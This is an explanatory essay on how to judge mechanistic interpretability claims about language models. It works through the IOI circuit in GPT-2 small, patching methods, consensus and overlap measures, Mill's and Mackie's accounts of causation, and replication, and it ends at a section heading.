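# Requiring cross-context consistency before accepting a mechanistic claim about a model

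## What a mechanistic claim is and what it means for it to recur

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Instead of programming these computations by hand, developers choose a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and the resulting network often works without anyone knowing how. Interpretability researchers interfere with specific parts of the trained network and observe what happens to the output. They usually publish a mechanistic claim, which is a statement that particular internal parts of a model, acting in a particular way, produce a particular behaviour.

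Requiring cross-context consistency means accepting a mechanistic claim only if the same mechanism reappears when the researcher changes the input, rewords it, alters the settings of the analysis or starts from a different random seed. Each of these conditions is a context, and recurrence is the share of tested contexts in which the mechanism reappears. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers in the field seldom report how stable or uncertain their results are. Recurrence may not always be the right requirement, depending on the type of claim.

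### Inside a transformer

Most mechanistic claims now concern transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through the network's layers, each of which contains attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Each of these components computes something from the current list and adds the result back, so after the last layer, the stream at any position is the starting list plus everything the components added. A final step converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

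An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds in information from them in proportion to those weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" a token when its weight is large. An MLP block works on each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve stored facts, while heads mainly route and combine information. Because all components' contributions add up, a component in an early layer can directly affect one many layers later.

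The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The demonstration notebook of TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, gives GPT-2 small a prompt that opens with "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model's top prediction for the next token is "Mary", with a probability of 70%. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that, across more than 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1.

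Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs what remains. They then assigned these steps to attention heads, which they numbered by layer and position within the layer. Their account of the milk prompt is as follows.

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and add a signal marking where the earlier occurrence stood. *Induction heads* produce the same signal by a detour: *previous token heads* have already copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "and", and the induction heads attend there.
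2. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and add something to the stream that turns the attention of later heads away from John.
3. Also at the final "to", three *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the names, now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the output. The logit of "Mary" rises.

Two more classes, one of which works against the right answer, bring the total to 26 heads in 7 classes. The account leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out all those after the first layer.

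### Ablation, patching and circuits

The evidence for an account like this comes from intervention. Attention patterns alone prove little, since a head can attend to "Mary" without its output affecting the model's output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that a name stood in a given place, but not which name it was or whether it had occurred before. Another version replaces the output with its value on a single other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports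 the argument for this version, which is that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real text would produce.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Take the milk prompt as the clean input, and as the corrupted input the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the corrupted sentence and saves the output of head 9.9 at the last token. Then comes a run of the clean sentence, in which the saved value overwrites that head's own output while everything downstream computes as usual. If $M$ stands for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of the head on this input is

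$$s = M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with the head patched}).$$

A large positive value means that the preference for "Mary" depended on what head 9.9 was contributing.

The copying can also go the other way. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "noising" for copying corrupted values into a clean run, which tests what is necessary for the behaviour, and "denoising" for copying clean values into a corrupted run, which tests what is sufficient to restore it. Suppose that two heads each suffice to deliver the name. Noising either one alone changes nothing, because the other still delivers the name, whereas denoising either one restores the answer. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called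 "backup name movers", took over the copying. A researcher relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. To make this exact, researchers draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and possible routes of influence as edges, and define a circuit as a selection of those edges. They can draw the graph in different ways. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a common version for GPT-2 small, in which the nodes are the token embedding, every head, every MLP block and the final logits, and each node has an edge to every later one. A head receives three edges from each earlier node instead of one, because it has three separate inputs (for computing where to attend, what to match against, and what to copy). The graph has 32,491 edges in total, with 31,320 into heads,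 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits.

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit recover 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### Features

Heads and MLP blocks are parts of the architecture, and there is no guarantee that a model's computation divides along the same lines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that they take to represent one concept. They hope to write an activation $h$ as a weighted sum of these directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with only a few nonzero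 weights $\alpha_i$ on any given input. For IOI, a useful feature might be one that activates whenever a name appears for the second time.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations accurately while using only a few features at a time. The training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a human or another model has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Because the SAE's training also has a random starting point, a claim about a feature depends on two training runs, the model's and the SAE's.

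### Five scopes

"Head 9.9 moves the name" can mean quite different things. At least five scopes are worth keeping apart.

1. *This input.* On the milk prompt, head 9.9 copied "Mary" into the output.
2. *Something this model can do.* GPT-2 small contains a head able to copy a name from earlier in a sentence.
3. *How this model does a task in general.* GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it.
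4. *How models of this kind do it.* Language models trained on English text identify indirect objects in that way.
5. *The absence of a mechanism.* Nothing in GPT-2 small makes it switch to the wrong name when a secret trigger word appears.

Sharkey and colleagues trace the difference between claims about one input and claims about a task to two research traditions, one on why a model made a particular decision and the other on how it solves a general class of problems. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between query-level circuits, which explain one prompt, and task-level circuits, which researchers get by combining results over a dataset. In this kind of work, the dataset defines the task. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied indirect object identification (IOI) using sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A general claim about how GPT-2 small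 identifies indirect objects is therefore strictly a claim about those templates until someone tests others.

A claim about what a model can do is existential, so one solid instance establishes it. It doesn't imply anything about how often the model does it. This scope suits a warning, such as that the model contains a mechanism for concealing an answer. Such a claim is easy to confuse with one about how the model usually works, because both tend to be worded as "the model does X by means of Y".

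In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats any single network as one draw from a population, fixed by its architecture, training data and initial parameters, and asks what a finding in one draw can tell us about the rest. One difficulty is that the finding has to be restated before it can generalise. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 9.9 of a retrained GPT-2 small to do what head 9.9 does in the original, though a head with the same function could recur. Even for the best-known circuit in the literature, the wider claim was in doubt from the first attempt to make it. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of these attended to the names.

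A claim that a model lacks a capability differs in kind from a claim that it has one. Barez and colleagues list absence among the things that most require looking inside a model, since behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is missing. Yet a claim of absence covers every input the model might ever receive, so a single counterexample refutes it. The only evidence that can recur in its favour is a failure to find the capability, and a weak method will consistently fail to find it even when it is there.

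### What can change between one test and the next

Contexts vary in kind as well. The word "seed" causes particular trouble, because it refers to at least three unrelated random choices.

| What changes | What stays the same | In the IOI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Model, wording, analysis | Other names, shops and objects in the same sentence frame |
| Wording | Model, task, analysis | The same situation in a different sentence frame |
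| Analysis settings | Model, inputs | Zeros instead of averages for ablation; a larger circuit |
| Analysis seed | Model, settings | Which 200 prompts the program happens to sample |
| SAE training seed | Model, its activations | A second SAE, trained from another random start |
| Model training seed | Architecture, training data | GPT-2 small trained again from other initial weights |

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish new inputs from new wordings. They also describe a further case, in which the circuit is held fixed, so the same parts recur by construction, but its faithfulness can vary widely from one input to the next.

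An analysis has more settings than the table suggests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes an analysis as a combination of eight choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the method of corrupting the input, the measure of success, the size cut-off, the prompt version, the seed, and the granularity at which the model is divided. Competent people disagree about several of these. The seed selects which prompts enter the sample, so changing it changes the inputs, and the paper warns against reading the resulting disagreement as randomness in the method. Even the model's measured accuracy on IOI varies with such choices. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, counting every prompt on which the right name scores higher than the repeated one, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small's SAE features on the same task, reports 79.7%.

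### The consensus rule

The simplest way to turn "it keeps turning up" into a criterion is to count. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, do this over inputs. For each input $x_i$ they score every component and keep the top few per cent, which gives a per-input circuit $C_i$. Computing exact scores is expensive: patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs of the model by the formula that Méloux and colleagues give. Li and Subramani therefore use fast approximations. The main one is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates the effect of a patch from the difference between the two activations and the slope of the output with respect to them. With $n$ inputs and $V$ the set of all components, the task's circuit at threshold $P$ is

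$$S_P = \left\{\, c \in V : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \,\right\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the component is in the circuit for that input and 0 otherwise. The fraction is therefore the component's recurrence, and $S_P$ is the set of components that appear in at least a share $P$ of the per-input circuits.

In a toy case with five inputs and three heads, suppose the circuits for the first three inputs each consist of heads A and B, the circuit for the fourth of A alone, and the circuit for the fifth of A and C. Head A appears in all five circuits, B in three and C in one, so their recurrences are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The rule keeps A and B at $P = 0.5$ but only A at $P = 1$.

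Both thresholds exclude head C, and the count doesn't show why C was rare. C may have entered the fifth circuit through measurement error, or it may have produced the answer on the fifth input. The rule also ignores the size of a component's effect. Suppose A has an effect of 1 on every input, while C has an effect of 10 on the fifth and none on the others. Averaging over the five inputs, as many circuit-finding methods do, gives C an effect of 2, against 1 for A, but a consensus rule still drops C. A consensus rule is therefore stricter than combining evidence over many inputs, because it requires a component to appear frequently.

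The formula allows contexts other than inputs. For example, one can find a circuit under each of ten analysis settings and count over those settings. But the formula does require that a component keep its identity across contexts. Within a single model this is automatic, because head 9.9 is the same head whatever the prompt or the type of ablation. To compare two training runs, of the model or of an SAE, one must first decide which parts of each run correspond.

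### Overlap and chance

Where the consensus rule looks at components one at a time, the Jaccard index compares whole circuits. It divides the number of parts two circuits share by the number of parts in either. For circuits of $k_1$ and $k_2$ parts that have $m$ parts in common, it is

$$J = \frac{m}{k_1 + k_2 - m}.$$

Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint circuits score 0. In the toy case, the circuits for the first and fifth inputs contain three heads between them (A, B and C) and share only A, so $J = 1/3$. Over all ten pairs of inputs, $J$ averages 0.6.

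Is 0.6 high? That depends on what two circuits with nothing in common except their size would score. Draw two random circuits of $k$ parts each from a model with $N$ parts. On average they share about $k^2/N$ parts, so together they cover $2k - k^2/N$, and dividing the one by the other gives a chance level of roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2N - k}.$$

For circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, where $N$ is 32,491, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.003, or one or two shared edges. For sets of 26 heads out of 144, it is about 0.1. An observed overlap of 0.1 is therefore no better than chance for the head sets, where it amounts to fewer than five shared heads, but for the 200-edge circuits it amounts to some 36 shared edges, about thirty times the number expected by chance. The chance level also rises with circuit size, reaching about 0.33 when each circuit includes half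 of the model, so anyone can raise a raw overlap score just by making the circuits bigger.

Uniformly random circuits are also a lenient comparison. If a method tends to pick MLP blocks whatever the task, its circuits will overlap more than chance for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. When Li and Subramani ablate random components as a control, they match them to the circuit in number and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. It makes sense to match random circuits in the same way when measuring overlap. Unequal circuit sizes have the opposite effect and lower the index. A circuit of 100 edges lying wholly inside one of 200 scores only 0.5, although the two analyses differ only in how many edges they include.

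Counting how often a circuit recurs is useful because the circuit depends on both the model and the method used to find it. Méloux and colleagues call it "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline" and not solely a product of the model. Suppose two analyses of GPT-2 small disagree about head 9.9. If they used the same prompts but different settings, the model did the same thing both times, so the disagreement comes from the analysis (or the two settings amount to different questions). If they used the same settings but different prompts, the model may have handled the prompts differently, and then low recurrence correctly describes its behavior. If the model was retrained between analyses, there are two networks, and both analyses can be right. The consensus rule returns a number in all three cases, but that number helps show whether a finding comes from the model or the method only if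 we know what varied.

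## What Mill's methods say about recurring causes

Counting how often a component appears does not show whether it causes anything. John Stuart Mill addressed the general form of this problem in *A System of Logic* (1843), and most of his answer applies to neural networks. He described five methods for finding a cause by comparing cases. Requiring recurrence amounts to one of them, which he considered an "inferior resource" for when nobody can run the right experiment.

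### Five methods and their counterparts

Mill uses capital letters for the circumstances present in a case and small letters for what follows from them. In the *method of agreement*, an investigator gathers cases in which the effect occurs and looks for what they share. Suppose A, B and C lead to a, b and c, while A, D and E lead to a, d and e. Only A is common to both cases, so the investigator concludes that A causes a. The *method of difference* needs just two cases, one with the effect and one without it, that are alike in everything except A. If A, B and C lead to a, b and c, but B and C alone lead only to b and c, then A is the cause of a or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill says this is how we know that a man shot through the heart died of the shot, because he was in full health a moment before and nothing else had changed.

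All five methods have close counterparts in interpretability.

| Method | What Mill compares | Counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Cases with the effect, which share only A | Find a circuit for each of many inputs and keep what the circuits share |
| Difference | Two cases alike except for A | Run the model twice on one input, ablating one component the second time |
| Joint method | Cases with the effect, which share only A, and cases without it, which share only the lack of A | Look for a component that is active whenever the behaviour occurs and inactive whenever it doesn't |
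| Residues | The whole effect, less what known causes explain | Ablate the known circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is left |
| Concomitant variation | Changes in the size of A and changes in the size of a | Scale an activation up and down and follow the output |

The joint method's name is misleading because the method applies agreement twice, first to cases with the effect and then to cases without it. Mill ranks it below a direct application of difference. Anyone who can intervene on a model can do better by using agreement to pick out candidates and then ablating them, an order Mill himself recommends. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) follow this order in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which studies Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated which neurons most influenced the next token on ten million prompts,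 grouped the neurons that appeared together unusually often, and then ablated the groups on prompts not used in the search.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a small example of the method of residues. The researchers ablated a group of features linked to naming the first letter of a word. The model still ranked single letters highly, but many of them were now other letters of the word, such as "K", "E" and "A" for "break". Something outside the group was evidently still extracting letters. But Mackie (1967), in *Mill's Methods of Induction*, restates the methods in exact logical form and shows that the remaining factor produces the remaining effect by itself only if the separate effects add up. In GPT-2 small they don't, because backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. It would therefore be wrong to credit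 the rest of the intact model with everything that survives the ablation.

Mill uses the method of concomitant variation for causes that nobody can remove, such as the earth's pull on a pendulum. The method suits neural networks because activations are numbers, and researchers often "steer" a model by adding more or less of a feature to its activations. However, Mill warns that a relation found within a narrow range may fail outside it, as formulas for the elasticity of steam had. Similarly, a feature that changes the output at ten times its usual strength may not have that effect at its usual strength.

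### What goes wrong with agreement

Researchers who require only recurrence are using the method of agreement. At a threshold of $P = 1$, the consensus rule keeps exactly the components that all the per-input circuits share, and a lower threshold only allows some exceptions. In practice, researchers find each per-input circuit by ablation or an approximation to it, so they have already applied something like the method of difference to each input. Counting recurrences afterward can only remove components, which may be errors or rare causes.

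Mill's own objection to the method of agreement is what he calls the plurality of causes. The same effect, such as heat, motion or death, can have different causes on different occasions. Mill points out that if the effect a has several possible causes, then in the two cases that shared only A, C may have produced a in one and E in the other, with A contributing to neither. The method would then wrongly identify A as the cause and reject C and E, the real causes, because neither was present in both cases.

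Suppose a researcher finds circuits for ten inputs, and head B delivers the answer on five of them and head C on the other five. Each head has a recurrence of 0.5, so a consensus rule with $P = 0.6$ returns neither, although each answer depended on one of them. Mill describes how to recognise this situation: "though no one is always present, one or other of several always is". He would then look for something the alternatives have in common, as physicists had done with heat from friction and heat from percussion. Heads B and C might, for example, write the same direction into the residual stream, and that direction would recur on all ten inputs.

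Mill thinks the number of cases matters because of plurality of causes, which he calls "the only reason why mere number is of any importance", apart from checking that the observations were accurate. If A is present in case after case and the cases are otherwise unlike, then either A is the cause or there are as many causes as cases, and the second possibility soon becomes hard to believe. Cases that differ only in ways already known not to matter add nothing. In his article, Mackie calculates how many cases a strict proof would take. If the effect may have alternative causes, and if the absence of something may count as a cause, then showing that A suffices takes one case for every combination of the other candidates being present or absent, with A present throughout, which is $2^n$ cases for $n$ other candidates. For one head of the 26-head IOI circuit, with the remaining 25 heads as the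 other candidates and ablation counting as absence, that is about 34 million cases. A large and varied sample can stand in for the full set, but the conclusion is then only probable.

Agreement across cases, however many, cannot rule out a condition that is always present. Mill remarks that every pendulum swings in the presence of both the earth and the sun, so agreement gives no reason to credit one over the other. Much of a transformer poses the same problem, because all of its components run on every input. A few neurons are influential so constantly that they would pass a recurrence test for any behaviour.

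### One intervention on one input

Plurality of causes does not weaken the method of difference. If B and C alone produce b and c, and adding A also produces a, Mill concludes that "in this instance, at least", A caused a or was an indispensable part of the cause, though the cause may be altogether different in other instances. He adds that two cases, one with A and one without, are enough for a rigorous conclusion, even given plurality of causes.

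If patching head 9.9 on the milk prompt weakens the preference for "Mary", then the head was contributing to that preference on that prompt, even if it contributes nothing on every other prompt in the dataset. So one clean intervention can support a claim about one input without any recurrence. It can also support the claim that the model contains a mechanism of this sort.

Mill thought that nature almost never supplies two cases alike in all respects but one, so he reserved the method of difference mainly for artificial experiments. Even in a laboratory, something else may change at the same time. According to Mackie, this is why experimenters repeat their tests. If a second piece of litmus paper turns red in the same liquid, a coincidence is less likely. A researcher who patches a value in a fixed network hardly has this problem, because the two runs share the same weights and input and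 differ only in the patched value and its effects.

Mill also allows that an effect may come from "the means employed to produce the change" rather than from the change itself. Zero ablation raises this concern because the unnatural states it creates downstream may themselves harm the output. Mill advised settling the doubt with further experiments. Here, that means replacing the activation with a value that the component takes on real text, and preferably checking that a second kind of replacement gives the same answer. These experiments repeat the test with different interventions on the same input.

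What, then, has such an experiment shown about the head? The best-known answer comes from Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*. Investigators conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Nor was it sufficient, because without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place, there would have been no fire. It was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, though not the only such set. Mackie calls this an *inus* condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an inus condition of the effect $P$ (which here is not the threshold) if

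$$P \text{ occurs exactly when } (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

where neither A nor X is sufficient alone. On the milk prompt, A could be the copying by head 9.9, X everything else that this route to the answer needs, such as the S-inhibition heads, and Y any other route.

This definition doesn't require a cause to recur. If short circuits start one house fire in ten, their recurrence across fires is 0.1, but they are still the cause of those fires. The low recurrence only means that most fires start in other ways.

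The definition also shows why the method of difference does not by itself exclude background conditions. The flammable material is as much an inus condition of the fire as the short-circuit is, and removing either would have prevented the fire. Mackie deals with this by specifying a causal field, the range of cases within which we want to know what makes the difference. "What causes influenza?" has one answer if the field is human beings in general and another if it is people already exposed to the virus. Researchers make the same choice, often without saying so, when they choose an ablation. Zeroing a component tests almost everything it does, including work that any English sentence would need. Patching in its value from the corrupted milk prompt preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so any effect depends on which name was repeated. Patching therefore excludes a component that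 does the same thing on all inputs, because its patched value is the same as its original one, whereas the method of agreement cannot exclude it with any number of inputs.

### When ablation misses a cause

Mackie adds another condition for saying that A caused the effect: no sufficient set of conditions without A was also present on that occasion. The fire investigators must rule out that someone knocked over a stove at the same moment. Networks often fail to meet this condition, and Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that single ablations then give the wrong answer in a predictable direction.

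In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one throw makes no difference, and by the method of difference neither throw was a cause. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. It could arise in a network if two neurons each drive a third close to its maximum activation, so that both together have little more effect than one alone. Ablating either neuron would then barely change the third's activation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes more generally that unchanged behaviour after an intervention need not mean that the component had no role.

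In Mueller's less artificial example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of inputs full of both kinds of term, the two detectors look interchangeable, and ablating one at a time may miss both. On a text about rivers, only the geographical detector is active, and ablating it has a visible effect. Mueller therefore wants varied inputs, but for nearly the opposite reason to someone applying a consensus rule. Varied inputs separate causes that usually act together, which helps only if the researcher keeps the causes that show up on the unusual inputs.

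If Suzy's rock arrives first, this becomes a case of *preemption*. Her throw broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. Mueller notes that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example, as is the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. Preemption is easier to uncover because a researcher can ablate the components already found and look for new ones that start to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to start from, so the researcher has to search sets of components. The heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

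A third way to miss a cause arises when dependence does not carry through a chain of events. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where a component can affect an intermediate step without measurably affecting the output. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in which a feature promoting the next number appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, for runs of numbers in any order, and for increasing runs. A search that scored components only by their effect on the output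 would tend to miss these features on every input, so the null result would recur as reliably as a real finding.

Effects in networks come in degrees, and a partial cause may have only a small one. Mueller argues that researchers can still miss such a cause, because they nearly always apply a cut-off in the end, which removes small effects. He also argues against accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the missed components would then be concentrated in those kinds.

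His remedy is to intervene in both directions, ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. He would count the component as a cause if either the ablation weakens the behaviour or the injection produces it. Injection would identify both Suzy and Billy as causes, since either rock alone would break the bottle. But if Billy's rock arrives second, it didn't break the bottle, and injection shows only that it could have. Likewise, a successful injection into a backup head supports a claim about what the model can do, but doesn't show what it did on the input being studied.

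Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the two-way approach into a procedure. They classify the edges entering a component as an AND gate if the component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions sum. They show that noising and denoising both find complete ADDER gates, but only noising finds complete AND gates and only denoising finds complete OR gates. An edge that only denoising finds is therefore an OR edge. The noising and denoising circuits have to be about the same size, or ADDER edges are misclassified. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, removing a single OR edge made little difference to the output. The edges entering an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, while those entering an AND gate typically came from heads with different roles.

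This explains some of the instability that a recurrence test detects. A method that looks for a small circuit will keep one edge of an OR gate and discard its equivalent, and Chen and colleagues note that the choice can depend on search order or random starting values. They ran each method under 30 analysis seeds, once with noising alone and once with noising and denoising combined. For Edge Pruning, one of the methods, the combination reduced the average difference between 1,000-edge IOI circuits by about 90 edges. To that extent, the edges had failed to recur because the model had two ways of doing the same thing on the same input, and the search had kept only one.

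In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. There were clear cases of preemption and plenty of general redundancy, but when several components push towards the same output, each usually adds a measurable amount and can therefore be found. Shilov and colleagues have since come close to demonstrating simultaneous overdetermination. One of their groups consists of six neurons, each in a different layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which together make the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, ablating nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original.

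| Neurons left in place | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, but removing it from the full group does almost nothing. This could be like Billy's rock arriving together with Suzy's, or like Billy's arriving second. Layer 14 is the last of the six layers, so ablating its neuron cannot have changed what the other five had already computed, and they did not switch on in response the way backup heads do. The experiment doesn't rule out that later layers compensate by making more use of the earlier neurons' signal when the layer 14 neuron is missing. The stripped-down setting also differs somewhat from how the model normally runs. With those reservations,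 the result fits Mueller's description of a group whose effect is the same whether all of its members are active or only some.

Under a consensus rule, a researcher who ablated these six neurons one at a time would find almost no effect from any of them, on prompt after prompt, and would discard all six. Yet the group does recur. Removing all six together substantially changed most of the predictions on a separate random sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an". *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network with specially designed MLP blocks, where ablating a single unit changed predictions negligibly. It recommends ablating a feature's direction, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it. By contrast, in another of Shilov and colleagues' groups, which copies names and other items from earlier in the text, removing one neuron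 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A researcher cannot tell which of the two kinds of group they are studying before running the ablations.

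## What replication and varied evidence add

Mill argued that looking at more than one case helps to check that the observations were accurate and to rule out alternative causes. Scientists now pursue these aims through different kinds of replication. A *direct replication* repeats a study as exactly as possible. A *conceptual replication* tests the same claim under deliberately changed conditions.

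### Repeating a test and changing it

The best-known direct replications come from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments. Between 36% and 68% of the replications succeeded, depending on the definition of success, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*. Their average statistical power was 0.92, so they should have detected about 92% of the effects if those effects were real and as large as expected. Chance variation in the new samples therefore explains few of the failures.

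A researcher who runs the same code on the same model weights and prompts, with the same analysis seed, should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the numbers differ, there is probably a bug or an unreported detail, and the original result is in doubt. Matching numbers show only that the original description was accurate. Drawing new prompts from the same templates adds a little more, because it rules out a lucky sample.

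A failure to replicate is harder to interpret when the conditions have changed. The original finding may have been wrong, or correct but narrower than its wording. The new test may also have been unable to detect the mechanism, for instance because it was run on the wrong layer. But a success under changed conditions is stronger evidence than a successful exact repetition, because nothing peculiar to the original set-up can explain both results.

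A finding can pass every direct replication and still fail once the conditions change. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes the psychologist Epstein's complaint that even replicable results were unlikely to hold "across minor variations in stimulus conditions". Suppose ablating head 9.9 weakened the IOI behaviour in every rerun on the original templates but had no effect on sentences from newspapers. The original measurement would still be valid, and only the general claim about GPT-2 small would need rewording.

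### Test items are a sample

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the problem with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. The first says that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second because hardly anyone cares about those six words in particular, even though it makes a claim about thousands of words that nobody tested.

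The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised this objection in the 1960s, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In statistics, a factor is *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the items tested, and *random* if those items are a sample from a larger population. Psychologists routinely treated their participants as random but their words as fixed, yet drew conclusions about language in general. Testing more participants, even a thousand, on the same six words does not show whether the result holds for other words.

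The same reasoning applies to prompt templates. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of a head on $k$ templates with $n$ prompts each. The effect varies between templates with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and between prompts from the same template with standard deviation $\sigma_P$. As an estimate of the average effect over all templates of this kind, the measured average has a standard error of

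$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{kn}}.$$

Filling the same templates with more names and objects shrinks only the second term. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and more than 100,000 prompts. If both standard deviations were 1, the standard error would be about 0.26. Treating the prompts as 100,000 independent observations would give about 0.0045, nearly 60 times too small. For a claim about templates in general, the prompts would be worth little more than 15 observations. Even 15 is generous, because the formula assumes that templates are drawn at random, and researchers normally write their own.

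Tal Yarkoni extends the argument beyond words in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argues that psychologists also intend to generalise over stimuli, tasks and research sites but rarely include these as random factors in their statistics. The verbal claim and the statistical test then concern different sets of observations, and the rate of false positives can rise dramatically. *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* describes one of his examples, a large replication of "verbal overshadowing", the finding that people who describe a criminal they have seen on film are then worse at recognising him. The replication found an effect similar to the original. Yarkoni argues that this still doesn't show that the effect generalises, because the stimuli and testing locations were samples too.

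A researcher can respond by testing more templates or by narrowing the claim. The claim "On these 15 templates, GPT-2 small relies on these heads" doesn't require treating templates as a random factor. The same argument applies to other choices that a general claim should hold across, such as the analysis settings or the model's training seed.

### How independently the tests can go wrong

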